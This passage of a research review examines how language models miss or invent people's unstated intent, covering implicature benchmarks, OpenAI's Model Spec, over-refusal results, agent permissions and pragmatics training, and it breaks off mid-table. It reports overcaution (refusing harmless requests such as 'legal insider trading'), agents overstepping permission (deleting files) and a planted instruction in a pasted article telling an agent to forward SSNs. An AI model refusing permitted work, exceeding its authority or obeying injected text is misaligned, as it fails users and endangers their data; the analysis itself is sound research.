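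The dataset's 271 items consist of the 144 short exchanges, 50 implicatures from recorded telephone conversations, 46 uses of "some" that imply "not all," and 31 passages from newspaper articles. Two linguists checked whether the implicatures were plausible and whether the added remarks cancelled them. Crowdworkers then rated how likely each implied statement was, with or without the cancelling remark.

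Models read the same material and judged whether the implied statement was true or false. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues calculated three scores:

- **Recognition** is the share of items on which the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False" before the cancellation.
- **Cancellation** is the share on which the probability of "True" falls after the cancelling remark.
- **Belief update** is the share on which the model does both.

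| | Recognition, short exchanges | Recognition, telephone | Cancellation, telephone | Belief update, telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

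The recognition test used by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues measures a hit rate, because every implied statement in it is one the speaker really implied. A model that always answered "True" would score 1.00, and one that always answered "False" would score 0. The paper concludes that the larger models recognize implicatures in natural conversation at about the level of chance, which is 0.50 for random guessing. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.44 on the telephone conversations, so it missed more than half of the implicatures, but the score doesn't show whether it misunderstood them or was cautious about answering "True." Qwen 3 4B matched people at 0.78, but it may simply have been readier to answer "True." The smallest Qwen model scored 0 on all four kinds of implicature, so it never favoured "True."

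The cancellation test comes closer to measuring invented intent. A model that still interprets Aya as meaning that Bo should buy the drinks, even after her second remark, is attributing to her a meaning she has withdrawn. But the score requires only that the probability of the cancelled meaning fall, so a model that went from 99% to 98% would pass.

The score can also make a cautious model look worse than it is. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated the GPT models' probabilities from ten sampled answers. If all ten were "False," the estimated probability of "True" was already zero and could not fall, so the model failed the item. GPT-5.4 Thinking's low cancellation score may therefore partly reflect its low recognition score. Even when the speaker explicitly denied the implicature, its score on the telephone conversations rose only from 0.36 to 0.50.

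A control experiment casts more doubt on the recognition scores. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the context and the speaker's words, then asked the models whether the remaining statement was true according to their prior knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B favoured "True" for 88% of the statements from the short exchanges, compared with 77% when it read the exchanges first. Gemma 3 27B favoured "True" for 95% without the exchanges and 67% with them. On "some but not all" statements, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both scored 100% without seeing the speaker's words.

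Some of these statements are safe guesses. Anyone might believe that some but not all places tax people heavily, so a model that agrees isn't necessarily inventing anything. But it would get the same point whether it had understood the speaker or ignored them. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better on this control. For statements from the short exchanges, it favoured "True" 44% of the time without the conversation and 81% with it, so the speaker's words did affect its answers.

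### Goals and indirect requests

Unstated intent also includes the goal behind a message. Yin, Li and Carenini (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *IntentGrasp*, which combines 49 existing datasets from 12 areas, including banking questions, toxic speech, scientific citations and news. The original labels were often too short to understand alone, so the researchers rewrote about 2,000 of them as full statements. For example, the label "uses" became an intention to use data or methods from the cited paper.

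The main test set has 12,909 questions. Each question has up to ten options, made up of every correct intent and random labels from the same dataset. All 20 models scored below 60%. Yin and colleagues estimated that people would score about 81%, based on the human scores and agreement rates in the original datasets.

They also report results on a harder set of 470 questions, the Gem Set. No model reached 25%, and 17 of the 20 did worse than random guessing. The low scores are partly due to how they chose the questions. They started with those that every openly available model had got wrong on its first attempt, so those models were bound to do badly. The results are more informative for proprietary models, which were not used to select the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 16.6% and GPT-5.4 11.7%, compared with 15.2% for random guessing.

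A wrong answer in IntentGrasp is hard to classify as missed or invented intent, because the alternatives are random and don't include a deliberate literal reading or a tempting over-reading. But the scoring does penalize extra guesses. Yin and colleagues give each answer an F1 score, so on a question with one correct intent, a model scores 1 for naming only that intent, 0.67 if it adds one wrong intent, and 0.5 if it adds two. "Lee has reservations, may resent Dana, and is probably after a favour" would score 0.5, because two of its three claims are unsupported. The model still never has to decide whether there is an intent to find, because the correct one is always on the list.

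*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests indirect requests that depend on a picture. Its benchmark, READI, has 57 Korean and 45 English items at three levels of indirectness: conventional requests ("Can you open the window?"), strong hints ("I wish we had some fresh air") and mild hints ("The air feels stuffy").

In one Korean item, a passenger says to a driver, "I think that spot over there is empty." The correct answer is that the passenger is suggesting they park there. A model reads too little into the remark if it picks "a statement explaining that there is an empty space," and too much if it picks a reproach to the driver for not noticing the space.

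Gemini 3 answered 93% of the English items and 88% of the Korean ones correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 82% and 78%. On the mildest English hints, Gemini 3 scored 87% and GPT-5.2 only 53%. Kim and colleagues list both over-interpretation and under-interpretation as errors the models made. They report that under-interpretation was frequent in Korean, where models often lacked knowledge of the relevant customs, but they give no counts for either error. Their definition of over-interpretation includes mistaking a simple remark for an indirect one, but no model could make that mistake on a scored item because all 102 remarks are indirect requests.

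Kim and colleagues also paired each remark with a picture from a different item. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 82% to 73% in English and from 78% to 65% in Korean, which they take as evidence that the models use the pictures. But guessing among four options would give only 25%, so GPT-5.2 could still identify most of the requests from the words and the options. Some remarks would be requests in almost any setting. When the request depends on the picture, however, a model that chooses the same request for an unrelated scene gets credit for an interpretation the scene doesn't support.

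### When every speaker is hinting

Most of these benchmarks share a limitation, which follows from how their designers choose the items.

1. Every speaker in the test means something beyond the words, and the correct answer states what it is.
2. The simplest way to invent intent is to find a hidden meaning where there is none. If every speaker is hinting, a model never has the opportunity to make this mistake.
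3. A model can therefore lose points for choosing the wrong hidden meaning, but not for assuming that there is one.
4. Suppose two models are equally good at choosing among hidden meanings, but one of them sometimes settles for the literal reading. That reading is always wrong, so the model that never settles for it will score at least as well and usually better.
5. A higher score can therefore come from better understanding or from a greater readiness to find hints, and accuracy alone can't show which.

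Suppose a careful reader correctly interprets 85 of 100 hints and takes 90 of 100 plain remarks at face value. An eager reader treats every remark as a hint and correctly interprets 90 of the 100 hints.

| | Careful reader | Eager reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 100 hinting remarks | 85 | 90 |
| Correct on 100 plain remarks | 90 | 0 |
| Accuracy on hinting remarks only | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on both kinds together | 87.5% | 45% |

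The eager reader would rank first on a benchmark made up of remarks that contain hints. But if only 100 of 1,000 everyday messages contained a hint, the careful reader would interpret 895 of the 1,000 messages correctly and the eager reader 90.

The argument applies most directly to recognition in ImplicatureX, where a model can get full marks by answering "True" every time. It is weaker for multiple-choice tests, because a model that always looks for a hidden meaning still has to pick the right one. On questions with four options, a program that ruled out the literal reading and guessed among the rest would average 33%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

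The table shows which of the benchmarks include null items, and whether a model can answer that the speaker meant nothing more.

| Benchmark | Null items | An answer meaning "nothing more" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues | None | Not available |
| Hu and colleagues | None in the tasks about a speaker's meaning | The literal option, which is always wrong |
| *DRInQ* | Probably some, but Arai and Ren give no count | The plain reading |
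| ImplicatureX | None for recognition; the cancelled items come close | "False," which is always wrong for recognition |
| IntentGrasp | None, since a correct intent is always listed | Not a standard option |
| READI | None | A literal option, which is always wrong |

*DRInQ* is a partial exception because annotators, not GPT-4o, decided the correct answers. In the item about the volume, they chose "Please lower the volume," which is what the parent openly asks for. A model that reads a hidden apology into it loses the point, just as it would on a null item. The hard set's score measures over-reading better when the set contains more items like this.

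Researchers often combine many such tests. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of 48 models over 16 pragmatics datasets, counting as correct the option that agreed with pragmatic reasoning. This rule leaves room for null items, because taking a plain remark plainly is also good pragmatic reasoning. But an average over all the datasets would hide a model's failure on null items. They also looked for the parts of a model that respond to other people's mental states, by comparing stories that require reasoning about those states with control stories that don't. A benchmark needs null items for the same reason, to show whether a model is responding to hints in particular or treating every remark as a hint.

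### How much the wrong options help

The wrong options in these benchmarks arguably already help detect over-reading, even without null items. A tester can count how often a model picks the literal option, the answer that nothing more is meant. In Hu's test, people sometimes chose the literal option and rarely chose the unsupported ones. A model that chose the literal option much less often than people, and the unsupported ones more often, would show signs of over-reading.

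Accuracy alone treats every wrong option the same, so researchers also need to report which options models chose. Hu and colleagues did this and could show that the models they tested leaned towards literal readings. If the literal option is always wrong, a benchmark penalizes only models that miss implied meaning, and it gives developers no reason to prefer a model that can recognize when a remark means only what it says.

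Unsupported options penalize invention only if they are tempting. In one option for Hu's irony item, the father in the car is remembering his wife's birthday, which few readers would believe. The wrong readings in *DRInQ* are harder to reject because each would be correct in another scene, but they mostly test whether a model can tell one hidden meaning from another. A model could become very good at this and still invent intent, for example by reading a reproach into every sincere question about homework.

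Tests such as the talent-show scenarios by Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke and the paired ironic and sincere remarks in *(RSA)^2* already include null items. *DRInQ* could include more of them without changing its format. For example, a tutor deciding where to begin a lesson might ask, "Have you done your homework?" and simply want to know. The plain reading is already among the five options, so a tester could report how often a model correctly chose it and how often the model chose a hint that wasn't there.

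Even a balanced set of hints and plain remarks would not cover cases where the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. *PRiME* (2025), a test of pragmatic reasoning about mental health, includes the label "Might be True," and models did worse on this label than on the others. Lee's reservations in context A call for such a label. If a test accepts only "implied" or "not implied," a model cannot answer that Lee plausibly has reservations, which is all the reply supports.

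## How assistants misread the people they serve

In most implicature benchmarks, a model chooses the right reading from a short list. A working assistant has to write a reply or take an action without such a list, and if it misreads someone, it can waste their time, insult them or delete their files. It may miss what the person wanted, or it may invent a detail, a goal, a harmful purpose or a permission.

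### OpenAI's standard

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, its published description of how it wants them to behave. On 29 October 2026, it reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and have to understand people's intentions to act sensibly in situations their instructions don't cover.

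In a passage from its updated Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in situations they didn't foresee, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

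Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the new version is similar in practice to the old one. He contrasts both with Anthropic's counterpart, the Claude Constitution, which relies more on character and virtue than on rules.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) asks the assistant to consider the plausible goals behind an instruction, but forbids it to pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor logically requires. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant can suggest what to say but must not contact the peer itself. So an assistant could help Dana write to Lee, but could not write to Lee on its own initiative.

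When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question. Several examples show how this works:

- A user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction, because the user can easily fix a wrong guess.
- A user asks who is on the roster of "the giants," a name that at least three sports teams share. The assistant should ask which team, unless it remembers that the user supports San Francisco.
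- A user wants help with a Valentine's card for her or his husband. The assistant should ask about the couple first. The example of a bad reply is a finished card about challenges the two have faced together, which the user never mentioned.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid guessing. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI prefers a playful, noncommittal answer, since a parent might be asking with a child listening. That answer works almost as well for an adult who is alone, so the assistant doesn't have to work out who is listening.

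The October 2025 version also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI includes the user's intent among the things an assistant may be unsure of, so confidently inventing what someone wants belongs at the bottom of the ranking.

An assistant with memory has more evidence about its user and more opportunities to misuse it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of the current request. For example, a user who follows the San Francisco Giants may be asking about the New York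 Giants.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Lee's reply in context A would be a difficult case.

### Working out the intent and ignoring it

Kwon's birdhouse messages showed that an assistant can register whether a person wants recognition or criticism and still not act on it. Kwon used a probe to read the sender's wish. To check whether the probe was just recognizing particular words, Kwon trained it on seven of the eight pairs of opening lines used in the messages and tested it on the eighth. A program that only counted words scored 48% on this test, about the same as guessing. Language models process text in a series of steps called layers, and in the small model Qwen2.5-3B the probe scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. It also scored 99% on two models that had only been through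 pretraining, so models seem to learn this distinction before developers train them as assistants.

In those messages, the sender more or less states the wish. Kwon then wrote messages that only hint at it. "It's a birthday present for my mom" suggests the sender wants appreciation, and "it's going in my portfolio" suggests they want scrutiny. The probe scored 87–95% on these across the six models. Counting words scored 65%, partly because messages about presents tend to sound warmer. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 83% on one model and 63% on another. The evidence that models infer an unstated wish is therefore weaker than the evidence that they register a stated one.

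A probe shows only that the information is present, so Kwon tested whether it can affect the reply by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards recognition raised the share of replies without unrequested feedback from 65% to 98%. Three raters, one of them Kwon, also judged a sample of 60 replies without knowing which came from the steered model. By majority vote, the share in this sample rose from 71% to 100%.

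However, steering strong enough to produce this result could also make the model override an explicit request. A developer who pushes a model hard enough towards recognition may end up with one that withholds criticism from people who ask for it, inventing a wish for praise instead of missing one. An explicit instruction worked about as well as steering and leaves the choice with the user.

Some of the failures were mild. One reply counted as a failure said the project was exciting and then added, "I'm here to help you with any feedback or guidance you need." Kwon doesn't claim that holding back such offers is always right. The models did respond differently depending on what the sender wanted. They offered feedback to 63–80% of the senders who had asked for blunt criticism, well above the rate for senders who wanted recognition.

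### Goals the user never had

A customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's checking account, emptying it and triggering overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use this imaginary case to introduce the common problem of people leaving goals out of a request because they wrongly assume the system already knows those goals.

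Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could recover missing goals in 500 planning problems. The problems were of five types from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks or operating satellites. They have exact answers, unlike most questions about what somebody wants.

1. A simulated person has two to six goals. For example, the person may want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot holding block 2.
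2. The robot's instructions leave out between one and five of these goals.
3. The person also has two to four false beliefs about the starting situation, and a plan that would work only if those beliefs were true.
4. The language model sees the robot's instructions, the true starting situation, the person's version of it and the person's plan. It then has to list all of the person's goals.

A person's plan is good evidence of their goals, because they expect it to achieve everything they want. But a plan also has by-products. Someone who drives to a shop for milk will park there, but parking isn't one of their goals. A model can therefore err by leaving out a real goal or by listing a by-product as a goal, and an answer counts as fully correct only if it does neither.

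None of the models asked a question unless told to. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan had each model write questions about the person's goals. Another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with access to the goals, answered in the person's place, and the first model then tried again. The table gives averages over the five types of problem for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that completed most of them.

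| | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing goals found | 39% | 54% | 58% | 55% |
| Answers with an invented goal | 17% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Answers fully correct | 18% | 24% | 29% | 24% |

Asking questions helped Gemma find more of the missing goals, and its share of fully correct answers rose even though it also invented goals more often. Most of the improvement came from the block-stacking problems, where that share rose from 13% to 42%. After asking, Qwen found slightly fewer of the missing goals, invented goals about three times as often and got fewer answers right. With a different prompt wording, Qwen's rate of invention rose from about 10% to 41%. A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, added goals to 82% of its answers on the block-stacking problems before asking questions and 88% after.

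The first row of Sikes and Sreedharan's table counts hits and ignores false alarms, as the hits-only reward does. If they had reported only that row, questions would seem to help one model a great deal and make little difference to the other.

The simulated person's answers partly explain these results. DeepSeek, which played the person, often listed the goals outright. At other times it gave wrong or misleading information, such as calling an incomplete list of goals exhaustive. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count how often this happened, so the rise in invented goals could come from models reading too much into accurate answers or from models accepting inaccurate ones. The sets of problems completed with and without questions also differ slightly, because some runs ran out of time. Gemma completed 92 satellite problems without questions but only 78 with them.

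### Requests that only look harmful

An assistant may refuse a harmless request because it infers that the user has a harmful purpose, or because it treats such a purpose as possible and avoids the risk. Either way, the user gets no help and often feels accused.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the assistant should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. If a user types "legal insider trading," the assistant should explain how company insiders can lawfully trade their own firm's shares. In the example of a bad reply, the assistant refuses because insider trading is illegal. It assumes the user has a guilty purpose and overlooks the word "legal."

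*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recover from such mistakes when the user explains. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and later mentions taking a course in social media marketing. For each request, Zheng and colleagues listed the information that someone with the harmless purpose would need, with 18 items on average. A model's score is the percentage of these items it provides.

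Across 14 models, the first reply covered 10.5–37.6% of the checklist when the model saw only the request. The range rose to 25.1–72.1% when the request came with its purpose, and was 37.0–75.2% in longer conversations where the user explained the purpose along the way.

The last range needs care because an item counts if the model provides it in any reply, and a longer conversation gives the model more chances. A fairer comparison is with conversations in which the user kept talking but never explained. Compared with those, an explanation added 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. The table gives the results for six of the models.

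| Model | First reply | Purpose given at the start | Conversation without an explanation | Conversation with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% |

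Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first replies scored badly because the models misinterpreted the user's intent, not because they lacked information. This is probably true of outright refusals. But the checklist describes what a marketing student needs, which a model can't infer from a question about impersonation alone. Stating the purpose both removes a reason to refuse and specifies what the answer should cover. The scores combine these two effects, so they overstate how much help the models withheld out of suspicion.

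Users got more help by explaining than by arguing. After users explained their purpose, the next reply scored 16.4 points above the model's average. When they objected to a refusal or reworded their request without adding anything new, it scored 7.1 points below average. Replies to remarks such as "I see, okay" scored 16.1 points below. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become more suspicious of users who disengage, but a model with no suspicions would also have little to add, because "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything.

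### What an explanation is worth

More help came with more harmful content. Zheng and colleagues had another model rate each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted a conversation as harmful if any reply scored at least 4. The share of harmful conversations rose from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% in conversations with an explanation for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this increase comes from counting more replies. GPT-5.4's average harmfulness rose by 1.3 points in conversations with an explanation, compared with 0.7 in those without one.

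Conversations with an explanation ended at a similar average harmfulness, between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model's first reply flatly refused, helped a little or helped a lot.

Every user in CarryOnBench is honest, so a model that believed every explanation would lose no points on the checklist. An implicature test in which every speaker is hinting has the same weakness. In CarryOnBench, only the harmfulness rating could reveal that a model is too trusting.

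Real users can lie. Suppose 2% of the people who ask about impersonation are planning a fraud, and they are as likely as anyone else to mention a marketing course. The probability that a user who mentions a course is planning a fraud is then still 2%. If those planning a fraud mention a course half as often as honest users do, the probability falls to about 1%.

A user's explanation of their purpose is much better evidence of what information would be useful than of whether the user is telling the truth. If a user says they are a marketing student, the assistant can explain how brands imitate a celebrity's tone. A fraudster who gets that answer instead of instructions for a fake account has gained little. An assistant can therefore answer the stated purpose without deciding whether to believe it. The results of Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this. Explaining the purpose increased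 help about as much as repeating the request with a harmless framing, but it raised harmfulness by 0.32 points, compared with 0.84 for the repeated request.

### Judging the reply instead of the user

OpenAI adopted a similar idea in September 2025, when it changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to "safe completion," according to its *Model Release Notes*. A model that can only comply or refuse has to decide whether a request is acceptable, which often means guessing why the person wants to know. With safe completion, the model gives as much help as it can within limits on what the reply may contain.

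Under the October 2025 Model Spec, for example, the assistant should provide neutral facts but leave out detailed instructions when information has both legitimate and harmful uses. It can describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms, but it must not give a recipe, whatever reason the user offers. A novelist and a drug dealer would get the same overview, so an assistant that mistakes one for the other still gives the novelist some help and doesn't give the dealer the recipe.

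This approach also makes grading easier. A grader can check whether a reply contains quantities and temperatures, but usually can't check why a user wanted them. A reward based on the content of the reply therefore gives a model less reason to speculate about people's motives.

Some harm depends on a person's purpose and hardly at all on the information. Suppose a user writes, "I want to get back at my brother," and then asks what time a gym closes. A closing time is harmless in itself, so a rule that considered only the reply's content would allow the answer. A model that ignored the stated motive would miss the user's intent.

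OpenAI accepts that users can mislead its assistant about their intent. The assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shop owner. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" and treats such deception as misuse, which it handles through its usage policies.

OpenAI still considers intent in some cases. The October 2025 version recommends an outright refusal when someone asks how to grow more of a dangerous biological agent, and gives the user's malicious intent as the reason. This approach is sensible because a purpose the user has revealed is evidence that the assistant should use. When the user has revealed nothing, limits on content can prevent much of the harm without requiring the assistant to guess.

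The results from CarryOnBench don't settle how well safe completion works. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 gave the most useful first replies of the five proprietary models, and few of those replies were harmful. But GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, gave the least useful first replies of all 14 models tested. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of one training method.

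### Permission that an agent only assumed

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending email, spending money or changing files. It has to work out both what a person wants and what they allow, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user wanted a tidy desktop but had not given permission to delete anything.

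Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the agent and the user need a shared understanding of what the agent may do. It should cover which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and check. The agent may take steps that the request logically requires, provided it tells the user what it will do. It needs confirmation before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply, even if it seems to be in the user's interest.

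In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London with a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant checks its plan with the user. The plan includes non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, neither of which the user had mentioned. Both are guesses, but the user can correct them in a few words. If the assistant had booked without checking, the user might have first learned of these guesses from a credit card statement.

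A user can also explicitly authorize an action without fully specifying it. Another user tells the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters "I don't read" and to delete promotional emails from the past six months. The user has clearly authorized both actions but hasn't said which newsletters they don't read, and the assistant can only estimate this from which ones they have opened. OpenAI wants the assistant to show the user a list first, and to suggest archiving the promotional emails so that the user can recover them.

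The words in a message may not even be the user's. A third user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. A literal-minded agent would carry out the instruction because it appears in the user's own message. More likely, somebody planted it in the article and the user didn't notice. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, the assistant drafts the summary, points out the strange instruction, and doesn't act on it unless the user asks again.

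These cases show why an agent can't assume that a literal reading is safe. In the desktop and newsletter examples, the agent goes wrong by filling a gap too freely, but in the pasted article example its mistake is taking the text at face value. OpenAI wrote the cases to guide its models, so they aren't evidence of how often agents exceed their permission.

The October 2026 revision changed the general rule about controlling side effects from a "root" rule, which no user can override, to a default that a user can set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. The change fits the distinction between stated and assumed permission, because the user has to set the rule aside explicitly.

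One part of the rule remains at root level. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that notices signs of a test and concludes that its actions don't matter has inferred permission from its surroundings. Under the revision, models also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or achieving the same result indirectly.

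Asking about everything would not solve the problem. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving requests automatically. Their approval is then no longer good evidence that they want the action, so the agent is again assuming permission.

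## What training for pragmatic understanding has achieved

Developers can try to correct such misreadings by training a model on more examples of implied meaning. Most researchers who have tried this wanted to make models less literal, and their trained models do miss less of what people mean. Few measured whether the models also invented less intent. In the most detailed count so far, cases of missed intent fell by almost half, but unsupported inferences did not fall.

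### Learning from explanations

Suppose one person asks, "Can you make a cake?" and another replies, "Can birds fly?" The reply means yes, because the second question has an obvious answer and the speaker implies that the first does too. A model trained only on the label "yes" has to infer this reasoning. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, tested whether models learn more when the training data includes the reasoning.

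They began with two existing collections of yes-or-no questions and indirect answers, one of which Ruis and colleagues had used in their test. GPT-4o-mini wrote more indirect answers to the same questions, with explanations of why each one meant yes or no. The researchers also wanted explanations that led to the wrong label, so that a model could learn to avoid them. But GPT-4o-mini's explanations usually supported the right label even when the researchers gave it the wrong one. A linguist therefore wrote 50 templates that imitate how people misunderstand a speaker who flouts one of Grice's maxims. In the cake example, a confused hearer might think the reply is irrelevant. The dataset has about 66,200 examples.

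Sravanthi and colleagues used it in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct explanation followed by the label. Training lowers the loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word of the target text. A word with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a word with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. The second was DPO, with the correct explanation and label as the preferred answer and a mistaken explanation with the wrong label as the rejected one.

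For comparison, they trained each model on labels without explanations. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers and over three test sets.

| Model | Before training | Supervised, labels only | Supervised, explanations | DPO, labels only | DPO, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
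| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

Sravanthi and colleagues found that explanations added 11.12 points on average. More than half of the total gain comes from one comparison, in which supervised training on labels had left Llama worse than before. Without it, the average gain would be about 6 points. Still, in the best result, Gemma with supervised explanations did about as well as Llama-3.1-70B, which is 35 times its size and had no special training. The content of the explanations also mattered, since F1 after supervised training fell to as little as 2% when the researchers swapped in mistaken ones.

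They report a larger gain over label-only training, 16.10 points, on tasks Gemma had not trained on, but label-only training had often made Gemma worse. Compared with Gemma before training, supervised explanations raised the average on three tests of inference between sentences from 59.0 to 62.3. On three other tests the average doubled, from 31.6 to 63.3, but more than half of that rise came from a single test of what expressions refer to. Gemma's starting score on that test was 15.8, low enough that it may have had trouble with the answer format.

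This training teaches a model to find the answer behind an indirect reply, so it reduces missed intent. It does little to discourage invented intent, because every reply in the data implies either yes or no. In one item, the question is "Do you have any big plans for the weekend?" and the reply is "I have a number of things to do this weekend." The correct label is "yes," although the speaker might only have errands to run. The model has no option to mark the reply as leaving the question open. The mistaken explanations used in DPO also imitate those of hearers who miss the point, so they train the model to avoid missing intent but not to avoid inventing it.

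### Comparing what was said with what could have been said

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to make the comparison on which the RSA model rests, between a speaker's actual words and the words the same speaker would have chosen with a different intention. Their method needs no human labels and no stronger model to learn from. The model being trained supplies almost everything itself:

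1. The model lists 1,000 everyday topics, such as healthy meal preparation. For each topic it writes six items, one for each of six areas of pragmatics, including implicature and metaphor. An item consists of a situation, a question and a short answer.
2. The same model checks whether each of the 6,000 items is clear, has one best answer and requires more than a literal reading. Park and colleagues keep the 3,000 items that it approves most confidently.
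3. The model answers these items with instructions to reason by contrast. If the speaker had meant X, they would probably have said Y. They said Z instead, so they more likely meant W.
4. A copy of the original model judges whether each answer agrees with the stored one. The model then trains on the approved reasoning without seeing the instructions, so that it learns to reason this way unprompted. For Qwen3-14B, this step used 2,759 examples.
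5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each item eight times, and the judge's verdicts determine the reward.

In the last step, an answer earns two points for being correct and one for being correctly formatted. The training program then adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the average for its group of eight answers and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose all eight answers have the right format but only two are correct. The correct answers earn 3 points and the others 1, so the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The correct answers get an adjusted score of +1.73 and become more probable. The others get −0.58 and become less probable.

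In an item based on context A, "Lee liked the slides" and "Lee is jealous" would both count as wrong, so this reward discourages some invention, unlike one that counts correct inferences and ignores wrong ones. But the model never trains on a remark that has no implied meaning. The instructions for writing items require a question that is "impossible to answer without pragmatic interpretation," and the check in step 2 is meant to remove any question that fails this requirement.

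The test set in *(RSA)^2* contains the kind of item that this filter would discard. Lara tries on a dress and asks Simon whether it fits. He replies, "Wow! That must be custom made!" and says it is clearly the perfect size and length. In one version the dress is far too long and Simon is being ironic, while in the other it fits perfectly and he means what he says. A model trained on both versions would have to use the description of how the dress fits to decide whether Simon is being ironic.

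### How reliable is the model's own judge?

Two members of the team checked the judge on 100 answers, and it agreed with them on 80. One can calculate from the detailed figures that it approved 50 answers, 11 of which the two people had rejected or declined to label. If the same rate held in training, about one in five approved answers earned a reward it did not deserve.

Park and colleagues did not report how many of those 11 answers were too literal and how many read too much into the situation. Answers that read too much into the situation would be harder for this method to correct, because the stored answers and the judge both come from the same original model. If that model tends to interpret neutral remarks as criticism, it may write an item whose stored answer is a criticism, approve the item, and then reward itself for finding the criticism. The human check would catch some of these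 errors, but it covered only the judge's verdicts on answers and did not directly test whether the stored answers were justified.

### Gains of about five points

Park and colleagues tested the trained models on the benchmarks by Hu and colleagues and by Ruis and colleagues, and on MetoQA, which covers expressions that stand for something associated with them, such as "blue jacket" for a sailor. They also trained a control model the same way, but with general advice about pragmatics instead of the instructions to reason by contrast. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-14B.

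| Test | Before training | Control | PRAGREST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
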